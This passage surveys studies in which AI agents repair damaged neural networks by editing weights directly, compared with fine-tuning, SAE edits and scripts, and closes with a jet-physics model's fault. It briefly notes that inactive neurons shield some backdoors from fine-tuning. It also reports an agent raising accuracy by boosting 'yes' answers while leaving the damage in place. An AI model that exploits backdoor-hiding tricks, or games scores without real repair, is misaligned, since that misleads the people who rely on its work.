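Fine-tuning took 0.6 seconds with a constant step size and about three seconds with the original schedule. It repaired more faults than Claude did, and with the original schedule it did little damage. Claude's advantage is that a physicist can read the three numbers it changed and know that the rest of the network is unchanged.

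The table leaves out Claude's mistaken edits. In one network with a hidden trigger, Claude blamed the wrong rule, and its edit broke 1,181 correct decisions without removing the trigger. It also edited one of five sound networks and broke 2,018 decisions. It judged only two of the five sound without the researchers forcing it to answer. Some of the new weights were as high as 20 million, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic. Most of these networks then sent every request to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have seen.

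Training only the neurons that Claude had edited did not reproduce its repairs. Many of those neurons had been almost inactive, and the training learned nothing from them. This is likely because an inactive neuron provides no gradient to follow, which also protects some backdoors from fine-tuning. An agent can write a new rule into inactive neurons, but gradient descent struggles to do so.

Reading the weights ranked last among the methods for finding faults. A simple statistic found all the hidden rules, because a network that ignores a rule has weak weights on that rule's inputs. Running all 21 on test requests separated the faulty networks from the sound ones in 0.4 seconds.

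### Vision models damaged in transit

The clinical rules supply unlimited labels, which suits fine-tuning. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a situation with few labels in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* When engineers move a vision model to a new system, it often still runs but becomes less accurate. The new software may supply images with inverted colours, or store a convolutional network's filters back to front.

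In most rounds, the researchers didn't tell Claude Opus 5.5 whether the model it was inspecting was faulty. Claude could run the model up to 50 times, on at most 500 images each time, and had to return a verdict and an edit. The researchers counted a model as repaired if recovery reached 80%. Over 183 runs, Claude repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones.

Many of these faults are simple to fix once the cause is known. If a filter has been flipped, for example, flipping it again restores it, so the agent only has to identify the fault and find the layer. Claude's repair succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the runs where it was wrong.

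To find the layer, Claude often used a record that some networks keep of their own training. Their normalisation layers store the variance v that each channel had then. Claude could measure the variance v̂ on the new images and look for the first layer where

median over channels of |log(v̂/v)|

was unusually high. A channel whose variance has gone from 2 to 8 scores log 4, or about 1.4, while an unchanged one scores 0. All 12 faults that Claude overlooked were in models without a usable record of this kind. When the researchers supplied one for a vision transformer, it overlooked none and repaired 8 of 12 faulty models instead of 4.

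Fine-tuning on the 200 to 500 labelled images did much worse than it had on the clinical networks. For a ResNet-50 with flipped filters, median recovery was 100% with Claude and 33% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of undamaged image classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. The result might have been different with 200,000 labels.

A script proved a stronger rival. After the main runs, Li and colleagues wrote one that tests for the faults they had planted, using what they had learned from Claude's solutions. It repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with Claude's 33, and left sound models alone. They then invented five new kinds of fault. Without changes, the script repaired 4 of 15 models, while Claude repaired all 15. These are the median recoveries:

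| New fault | Claude | Script | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with the wrong sign | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| Filters shifted by one position | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| Input channels in reverse order | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Pairs of classes exchanged | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Normalisation weights and biases exchanged | 100% | 61% | 91% |

The researchers chose these faults knowing that the script did not cover them, and adding five tests to the script would have closed the gap. Claude's advantage was that nobody had to think of the tests beforehand. It was weaker on faults without a simple inverse. When a layer's channels had been shuffled, it sometimes recovered the order and sometimes just switched the damaged part off. It also tended to stop after repairing one fault, even when a smaller one remained.

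Changing the behavior of an undamaged model may reduce accuracy more than repairing a damaged one. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) had agents edit image classifiers on request, for example to stop a model from confusing two classes. Li and colleagues report that these agents nearly always changed only the final layer and that accuracy stayed three to four points below that of the unedited network.

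### Language models, search and LoRA

In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged five small language models by adding a direction to columns of two MLP matrices, which spoiled the models' answers in a task about opposites such as hot and cold. To repair the models, an agent could choose the layers, columns and strength, and how to estimate the direction, but a program carried out the projection. The other methods used the same kind of projection without an agent.

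On two of the models, the agent did as well as black-box search, which tries settings and keeps those that score best. On Pythia-70M, the agent reached 65.6%, while black-box search reached 0% and a fixed projection without any search reached 66.2%. When the researchers also damaged the attention weights, the agent and a script both raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 71.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the projection. LoRA did better in some of the other tests.

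Projection also doesn't undo the damage exactly. Suppose a column was originally (1, 2) and the fault added (3, 0), making it (4, 2). Projecting out the horizontal direction gives (0, 2), which removes the fault's 3 but also the original 1.

Agents did better in a comparison that involved learning new tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked agents to make weaker models perform a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the agents measured how examples shifted the model's activations and wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models matched models trained with fine-tuning and LoRA on the same examples but did worse when the wording changed. One agent fell behind fine-tuning once the researchers counted its unfinished runs.

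### A repair that depended on rounding

Planted faults make repairs easy to score, but the planting can leave clues. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) planted faults in two models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M. He multiplied rows of one matrix by various factors, added noise to another and reversed the signs of some rows in a third. GPT-6 Astra then had to repair the models without knowing where the damage was.

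Both models' original weights are in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The damaged files used 32 bits per weight, and in an undamaged weight the extra 16 bits are all zero. Multiplying a weight in 32-bit arithmetic makes some of those bits nonzero. For example, 1.5 × 1.37 is 2.055, but the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/64 in that range, and the nearest is 2.0625, so a weight of 2.055 must be damaged. The extra bits also help identify the factor, because dividing the row by 1.37 returns every weight to a value the format can store. Dividing by half or twice 1.37 does the same, so Astra chose the factor that made the row's size most like its neighbours'.

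Astra noticed this without any help. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights to 16 bits, which removed the clue but left the fault. Both models gave the same answers to every test question as before. The table shows accuracy before and after each repair:

| Damaged weights | Repair | SmolVLM | LFM2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rounded | Astra | 38.5% → 83.9% | 55.5% → 72.5% |
| Not rounded | fixed script | 38.5% → 79.2% | 55.5% → 73.7% |
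| Rounded | Astra | 38.5% → 38.8% | 53.8% → 57.5% |
| Rounded, damaged weights marked | Astra | 46.9% → 72.9% | 47.9% → 76.0% |
| Rounded, healthy weights marked | Astra | 46.9% → 45.8% | no valid edit |

The undamaged models scored 83.3% and 75.0% on the tests in the top two rows, so Astra had repaired the damaged versions almost completely. After rounding, five of six attempts on SmolVLM ended without an edit. On LFM2-VL, where the factors were larger, most attempts still found the rescaled rows, but none found the noise.

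The marks in the bottom rows are the best evidence of what guided Astra. Each mark changes a weight by at most 0.00000012, too little to affect any answer. Astra edited the damaged weights again when Aluguvelly marked them, but it did not repair SmolVLM when he marked healthy weights there instead.

Rounded weights still contain weaker evidence. For example, if we multiply 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by 1.4 and round, we get 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which skips 2 and 5. A rescaled row has similar gaps in its stored values. Astra used these gaps in SmolVLM after Aluguvelly added a sentence to the prompt suggesting that it compare such patterns across rows. He then compared its repairs with simpler methods on six rounded versions of SmolVLM:

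| Repair | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Astra, no hint | 0 points |
| Astra, hint about the wrong bits | 0.7 points |
| Astra, hint about the gaps | 19.7 points |
| Fixed rule based on the gaps | 4.2 points |
| LoRA | 25.3 points |
| Fine-tuning the whole matrix | 36.5 points |

Fine-tuning recovered almost twice as much accuracy as the agent did with the hint. It wasn't blind, because Aluguvelly specified which matrix to train, but it stayed well ahead when both methods could change only the same unusual rows. Fine-tuning changed nearly every weight in the matrix and brought it no closer to its original state, whereas Astra's edits with the hint removed 84% of the difference from the original on average. Fine-tuning compensated for the damage without undoing it. A developer who cares only about accuracy would still choose fine-tuning.

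### Understanding the network or reading the damage

The clinical study gives some evidence that agents do read weights. When Nusrat and Nusrat withheld the weights, Claude guessed each time that the jawbone rule had failed, and predicted the wrong kind of failure. With the weights, it correctly named the failed rules in all nine networks where other rules had failed. But each of these faults was visible in individual neurons. Claude did not reliably find hidden triggers or recognize when a network had no fault, and both tasks probably require following many neurons at once.

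Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is more sceptical about whether agents can read weights. He points out that the prompt in the game experiment labelled the inputs as players, obstacles and so on, which gave Astra a strong hint about what the weights meant. Li and colleagues report that in Ahmed's own tests without tools, Claude combined correct local arithmetic with expectations about familiar datasets, and failed when he changed the order of a familiar dataset's labels. He warns that an agent may find a successful edit by search rather than by understanding the weights.

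Knowledge of how networks learn can also be enough for a repair. In one of Li and colleagues' faults, they had added 6 to an object detector's bias for "background", so it overlooked objects. Training changes the bias of each class in proportion to

∂L/∂bₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is right, the slopes are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Biases that start near zero should therefore still add up to about zero after training. Two of the three agents found that they added up to 6.03, with the excess all in the background entry, and subtracted it. They inferred the cause from a general fact about training, though they didn't need to know how the detector recognises anything.

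Repairing the vision-language models required even less understanding of the weights. Aluguvelly notes that the agents used evidence such as leftover digits and unusual row sizes, none of which requires knowing what the weights compute. In one attempt, Astra used no evidence of the damage at all. A rounded LFM2-VL answered "no" to 94 of 96 questions, so Astra strengthened the model's representation of the word "yes". Accuracy rose by 8.3 points, but the damage remained.

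Whether an agent's repair transfers depends partly on what the agent relied on. Programs that Astra wrote from unrounded weights restored at least 98.6% of the rescaled weights in other copies of the same model with unrounded scaling faults, but they made no edits to rounded copies. Those programs would do nothing if real damage doesn't leave the extra digits that unrounded scaling does. One program written from rounded LFM2-VL weights lowered another copy's accuracy from 52.1% to 13.5%, mostly because the model began adding words after its answer. Aluguvelly recommends that future studies include a rounded control.

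Developers can often do without an agent. Li and colleagues advise first comparing the damaged model with the original, if it is available, because that locates most conversion errors directly. If the kind of fault is familiar, a script is as accurate as an agent, runs faster and gives the same result every time. Fine-tuning repaired every clinical network in seconds when there were plenty of correct labels. An agent is more useful when nobody knows the cause, labels are scarce and the damage has changed the form of the original information without destroying it. It may also be worth using when someone has to check every changed weight, if they test the edit in the arithmetic the network will run in. Developers may need the agent only once for each kind of fault, because they can add its test to their script.

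## A particle-physics model repaired in three ways

Researchers had planted most of the faults that agents repaired in those studies, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found one that nobody had planted while they were preparing a control for an interpretability study. A large physics model changed its answers when they added a single, very weak particle to its input. They traced the cause, repaired the fault separately with SAE features, AI agents and fine-tuning, and scored all three repairs on the same test data.

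### One weak photon

Proton collisions in accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. ATLAS's *Machine learning is revolutionising our understanding of particle “jets”* (2023) explains that the flow of energy inside a jet helps physicists identify the kind of particle that created it. A W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, can decay into two quarks, and if it is moving fast enough, both end up in the same jet. Programs called taggers separate these W jets from QCD jets, the background jets produced by single quarks and gluons.

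Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Framework for All Tasks Involving Jet Physics*, introduced OmniLearned, a transformer that they trained on more than a billion jets from seven datasets. Other physicists can adapt it to their own tasks instead of starting from scratch, and Berkeley Lab reports that it has also proved useful in cosmology and molecular physics. Each particle in a jet is a token, and a few extra summary tokens gather information from the particles. A classifier then uses the summary tokens to assign probabilities to 210 classes of jet. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did most of their tests on the smallest version, which has 3.3 million parameters, and turned two of its classes into a W tagger:

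F_W = ln(p(W) / p(QCD))

If p(W) is 0.6 and p(QCD) is 0.03, the ratio is 20 and the score is 3.0. They set the threshold so that 80% of W jets passed, along with 2.0% of QCD jets.

Then they added one photon with 0.1% of the jet's transverse momentum (the part at right angles to the beam). A photon that weak hardly changes the jet, but the share of W jets that passed fell from 80% to 54%. A weak neutral hadron, another uncharged particle, lowered it to 46%. The score of a W jet shifted by about 2.4 on average, an elevenfold change in the ratio.

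Physicists want measures of jets to be infrared safe, meaning that the effect of an added particle must shrink to zero as its energy does. The lowest-energy particles in a jet are near the limit of what a detector can register, so a tagger that depends on them depends partly on the detector. In one test, the researchers used the tagger's scores to estimate the share of W jets in a sample where the true share was 25%. Their estimate was 25% on the normal jets and 12% on the altered ones.

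### Tracing the fault to the training data

The first clue came from varying the photon's momentum. As the researchers lowered it from 10 GeV (a unit that physicists use for energy, momentum and mass) to 0.85 GeV, the photon's effect on the score slowly declined, as it should, but below 0.85 GeV the effect jumped. The weakest photons in JetClass, the training dataset that supplies the W and QCD classes, have a momentum of about 0.85 GeV. Charged particles caused no such jump.

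Next they looked at the attention heads, which compute their shares from a score s for each token:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In the last layer of OmniLearned's body (the part that all its tasks use), one head gave the added photon 57% of the summary tokens' attention on average. No other head in the body gave the photon more than 5%. If a jet has 50 other particles that all score 0, the photon needs a score of 4.2 to get 57%, because exp(4.2) is about 67 and 67/(67 + 50) is 0.57. With a score of 0, it would get 2%.

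Attention shows that a head takes in the photon, but not that this affects the answer. The researchers therefore patched in each head's output from the unaltered jet, one head at a time. Patching the head in the last layer removed 58% of the change in F_W. An earlier head and one in the classifier accounted for 19% and 17%, and no other head accounted for more than 12%.

The cause was a difference between two training datasets. *Accelerating Resonance Searches via Signature-Oriented Pre-training* (Li, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) introduced JetClass-II, which follows the same simulation procedure as JetClass but also simulates overlapping collisions and their removal. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that 71% of JetClass-II jets contain at least one neutral particle too weak to appear in JetClass. The two datasets have separate class labels, so such a particle helped OmniLearned choose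 the right class during training.

When the researchers added a 0.3 GeV photon to a JetClass W jet, the probability that OmniLearned assigned to the JetClass classes fell from 99% to 1.5%, and the probability of the JetClass-II classes rose to 98.5%. The tagger was then comparing two classes that shared at most 1.5% of the probability. Training had not rewarded the model for getting their ratio right on jets that it classified as JetClass-II.

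An earlier model, OmniLearn, was trained only on JetClass and showed no such sensitivity. This supports the explanation, but it isn't a clean control because Bhimji and colleagues had also changed the architecture. Retraining OmniLearned without JetClass-II would be a better test, but it would take a lot of computation, since the original training used up to 512 processors at once.

Much of this diagnosis could be made from the model's outputs alone, which show both the jump at 0.85 GeV and the switch between datasets. Patching located the fault inside the model, and the SAE edit required that location.

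### The filter and the three repairs

Once the researchers knew the cause, the simplest remedy was a filter that deletes every neutral particle below JetClass's limits before the jet enters the network. They used the filter as a reference, since a repaired model's output for a full jet should match the original model's output for the filtered jet.

For the SAE edit, they trained one SAE on the particle tokens entering each of the three heads. In each SAE they looked for a feature that was active on the added particles and rarely on real neutral particles from JetClass. The feature for the main head was active on every weak neutral particle they added and on 0.8% of the real JetClass ones. If u is the feature's direction, scaled to unit length, and W_K holds the weights that the head uses to score particles, the edit is

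W_K′ = W_K(I − uuᵀ)

where I leaves a vector unchanged. This is ordinary projection, and it prevents the head from telling particles apart along u.

As a check, the researchers first removed the main head's feature while the model ran. The head's attention to a 0.3 GeV photon fell from 72% to 9%, and the change in F_W shrank by 40%. Removing a random active feature had no effect, so the result was specific to the feature the SAE had found. Single neurons identified the weak particles less cleanly than the SAE feature did. The researchers didn't compare the SAE with a difference between average activations, the simple method that beat SAE features at steering in *AxBench*.

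The second repair used weight-space programming, which Takehi and colleagues introduced. Claude Opus 5.5 received the model's code and weights and could query the model 50 times, but could not compute gradients. The prompt didn't mention the fault or its location. The prompt stated only that every jet had a reference answer, which Claude could request. These answers came from the filtered jets, and Claude had to discover that they did not account for weak neutral particles.

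Most of the agents' edits used a few neurons in an early layer to detect such particles, then hid those particles from the attention heads. None worked mainly by changing the head that patching had identified. As with stored facts, the fault could be fixed outside the part of the model that carried it.

For fine-tuning, the researchers trained LoRA matrices on 10,240 jets with the error function

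L = L_hold + 30·L_soft + 10·L_phys

L_hold penalises changes in the model's predictions on unaltered jets, and L_soft penalises any reaction to an added weak particle. L_phys penalises changes in how the model reacts to real differences between jets. The researchers imitated these differences by widening a jet by about 10%, raising its energy by 5%, or dividing its momentum among softer particles.

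### Results on the smallest model

In the table, remaining response is how strongly the class scores still react to a weak neutral particle, as a fraction of the original reaction. Physical response is the same ratio for each of the three real changes, and the table gives the one furthest from 1.

| Repair | Remaining response | W jets accepted with the photon | Physical response | Parameters changed |
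|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| Input filter | 0.01 | 79% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, attention modules | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Fine-tuning, whole body and classifier | 0.10 | not given | 0.42 | 206,868 |
| SAE edit | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agent, median of three runs | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |

The filter did best, and it is the right choice for a physicist who only wants a working tagger. It would also protect the model on any other task, because the weak particles never enter the network. Editing the weights, however, gives the correction to everyone who downloads the model, even if they don't know about the fault.

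The agent and fine-tuning removed the fault about equally well. Their results, 0.05 and 0.06, differ by less than the agent's own runs, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. The agent did less damage, since its physical response stayed between 0.93 and 1.01 in all three runs. Fine-tuning also weakened the reaction to stronger photons, which a tagger should react to. After fine-tuning, an 8 GeV photon changed the score by 0.55 instead of 1.4. The other two repairs left this reaction unchanged.

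The SAE edit changed the fewest parameters, but it removed the least of the fault and had a worse physical response than the selected fine-tuning. So the number of changed parameters is a poor guide to side effects. Removing only half of each direction raised the physical response to 0.87, but the remaining response was 0.30.

### How blind was the fine-tuning?

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used the diagnosis to choose which parts of the model to fine-tune, so the fine-tuning baseline was not blind. They trained only the body's attention modules and a small network that adjusts attention between pairs of particles. Training the whole body and the classifier cut the physical response to 0.42 and lowered accuracy on ordinary jets by 0.6 points, while the narrower training hardly changed accuracy.

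It is less clear how much the diagnosis helped. The selected version trained attention modules throughout the body, not just the heads that patching had found. Developers often apply LoRA only to attention weights anyway, so a developer who knew nothing about the fault might have made the same choice. The researchers also report no run that trained an equal number of weights elsewhere. Training fewer weights may have prevented some of the damage, regardless of which weights were trained.

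In other ways the comparison was unfair to fine-tuning. Its error function also penalised an unrelated flaw, the model's reaction when one particle splits into two. L_phys also sometimes rewarded the fault. Dividing a jet's momentum among softer particles can push some of them below JetClass's limits, and the repaired model was then trained to react as the faulty one had. Most importantly, fine-tuning did not use the reference answers, though training the model to reproduce them would have been a natural baseline.

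The researchers also ran agents that received only a description of the fault, which is closer to the information used in fine-tuning. The remaining response after these agents' repairs was 0.14, so fine-tuning removed more of the fault, though the agents' physical response was slightly better at 0.95.

A third group of agents received the full explanation, including the cause, the limits and the filter's code, and left a response of 0.02. They also got close to the reference answers faster. But on the largest model they did worse than the agents that had only the reference answers. So a full explanation did not consistently beat examples of the right behaviour, though in this case the examples came from the explanation.

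### A newly trained head

A repair can make one set of outputs look right but leave a fault inside the model that may still affect other tasks. A related study, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026), shows how differently two tasks can use the same activations. Its model estimates the direction of neutrinos from signals in Antarctic ice. Removing features for signal quality and brightness hardly changed the predicted direction, but a second head, trained on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error, did depend on such features.

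For OmniLearned, the researchers therefore froze the body of the faulty model and of each repaired model, and trained a new linear head on each to predict a jet's mass from the body's output. The photon changes a jet's true mass by only 0.2 GeV, but it changed the faulty model's prediction by 10.6 GeV on average, about twice the head's normal uncertainty. After the SAE edit or the agent's edit, the change was 1.1 GeV, less than the 2.0 GeV caused by a 3 GeV photon, which is strong enough to occur in JetClass. After fine-tuning, the change was still 5.0 GeV.

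One likely reason is that the fine-tuning objective covered only the classifier's outputs. Suppose the body produces two numbers, the classifier uses only the first, and a photon changes them from (2, 1) to (5, 4). Training can satisfy the objective by restoring only the first number, giving (2, 4). The photon then no longer affects the classifier, but a new head could still detect it from the second number. The SAE edit and most of the agents' edits instead change the model where it takes in the weak particle, so the particle has less effect on the body's output.

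The methods differed less on the other tests. The researchers could build nine taggers from JetClass's classes, and the fault had lowered the share of jets each accepted from 80% to between 12% and 61%. Every repair brought all nine back to at least 74%. OmniLearned can also generate jets, and a 0.3 GeV photon had changed the mass of a generated jet by 1.1%. The repairs reduced this change to 0.2% or 0.3%, below the 0.4% caused by the stronger photon.

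### Larger models and repeated runs

The main advantage of the guided edits on the new mass head did not persist as the model grew. OmniLearned also comes in versions with about 60 million and 400 million parameters. The table shows how much the predicted mass and the generator's next step changed when the researchers added the weak photon. The comparison rows show the original model's response to the 3 GeV photon.

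| Model | Repair | Remaining response | Predicted mass | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | None | 1 | 8.1 GeV | 3.7% |
| Medium | Fine-tuning | 0.03 | 3.0 GeV | 1.1% |
| Medium | SAE edit | 0.35 | 1.5 GeV | 2.6% |
| Medium | Agent | 0.03 | 0.9 GeV | 3.7% |
| Medium | *Comparison photon* | – | 2.9 GeV | 1.6% |
| Large | None | 1 | 16.4 GeV | 5.9% |
| Large | Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 1.8 GeV | 1.9% |
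| Large | SAE edit | 0.58 | 6.5 GeV | 5.0% |
| Large | Agent | 0.04 | 0.4 GeV | 0.6% |
| Large | *Comparison photon* | – | 1.9 GeV | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning brought the mass head's reaction down to about the level of the comparison photon in both larger models. In the largest, it did much better than the SAE edit. The physical response also improved, to 0.95 and 0.98. Fine-tuning's failure on the smallest model therefore doesn't show that it generally treats only the symptom.

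The SAE edit became weaker because the fault was spread over more heads. In the largest model, the strongest head carried at most 25% of the effect, and five others carried between 10% and 17% each. The researchers edited four heads in that model. Editing more might have removed more of the fault, but a repair that depends on finding every head involved gets harder as models grow.

The agents' edits removed most of the fault at every model size but varied from run to run. On the smallest model with the same prompt, the difference from the reference answers varied by almost a factor of three, and the edits changed between 142 and about 10,000 parameters. The 142-parameter edit worked well, with a remaining response of 0.06. On the largest model, one edit changed more than 400,000 parameters.

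In two of three runs on the medium model and one of three on the large one, the agent repaired the classifier but left the generator reacting to the photon as before. According to Bhimji and colleagues, the classifier gets its answer from the summary tokens, while the generator discards them before its output. An edit that protects only those tokens could therefore repair the classifier but not the generator. Fine-tuning repaired the generator at all three sizes. An agent run cost between 9 and 16 dollars, so a developer could afford several and keep the edit that passes tests on every task.

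### Building the property in

None of the repairs makes OmniLearned strictly infrared safe. When the researchers lowered the energy of the added particle to a thousandth of a GeV, the repaired models still reacted slightly, and the reaction did not shrink towards zero.

A network can have this property by design. Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, built networks that distinguish quark jets from gluon jets and summarise each jet as

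G = Σ zᵢHᵢ

where zᵢ is particle i's share of the transverse momentum and Hᵢ is the vector the network has computed for it. A photon with 0.1% of the momentum enters this sum with a weight of 0.001, whereas OmniLearned's faulty head gave such a photon 57% of its attention. The same kind of weighting inside the network limits the photon's influence on the other particles' vectors.

Adding a particle that weak left these networks' performance essentially unchanged but made an ordinary network slightly worse. With a particle carrying 10% of the momentum, the ordinary network could barely tell the two kinds of jet apart. On unaltered jets, all the networks performed about equally well, so the constraint reduced accuracy very little. But Konar and colleagues imposed it before training, so developers who already have a model like OmniLearned would have to change its architecture and retrain it.
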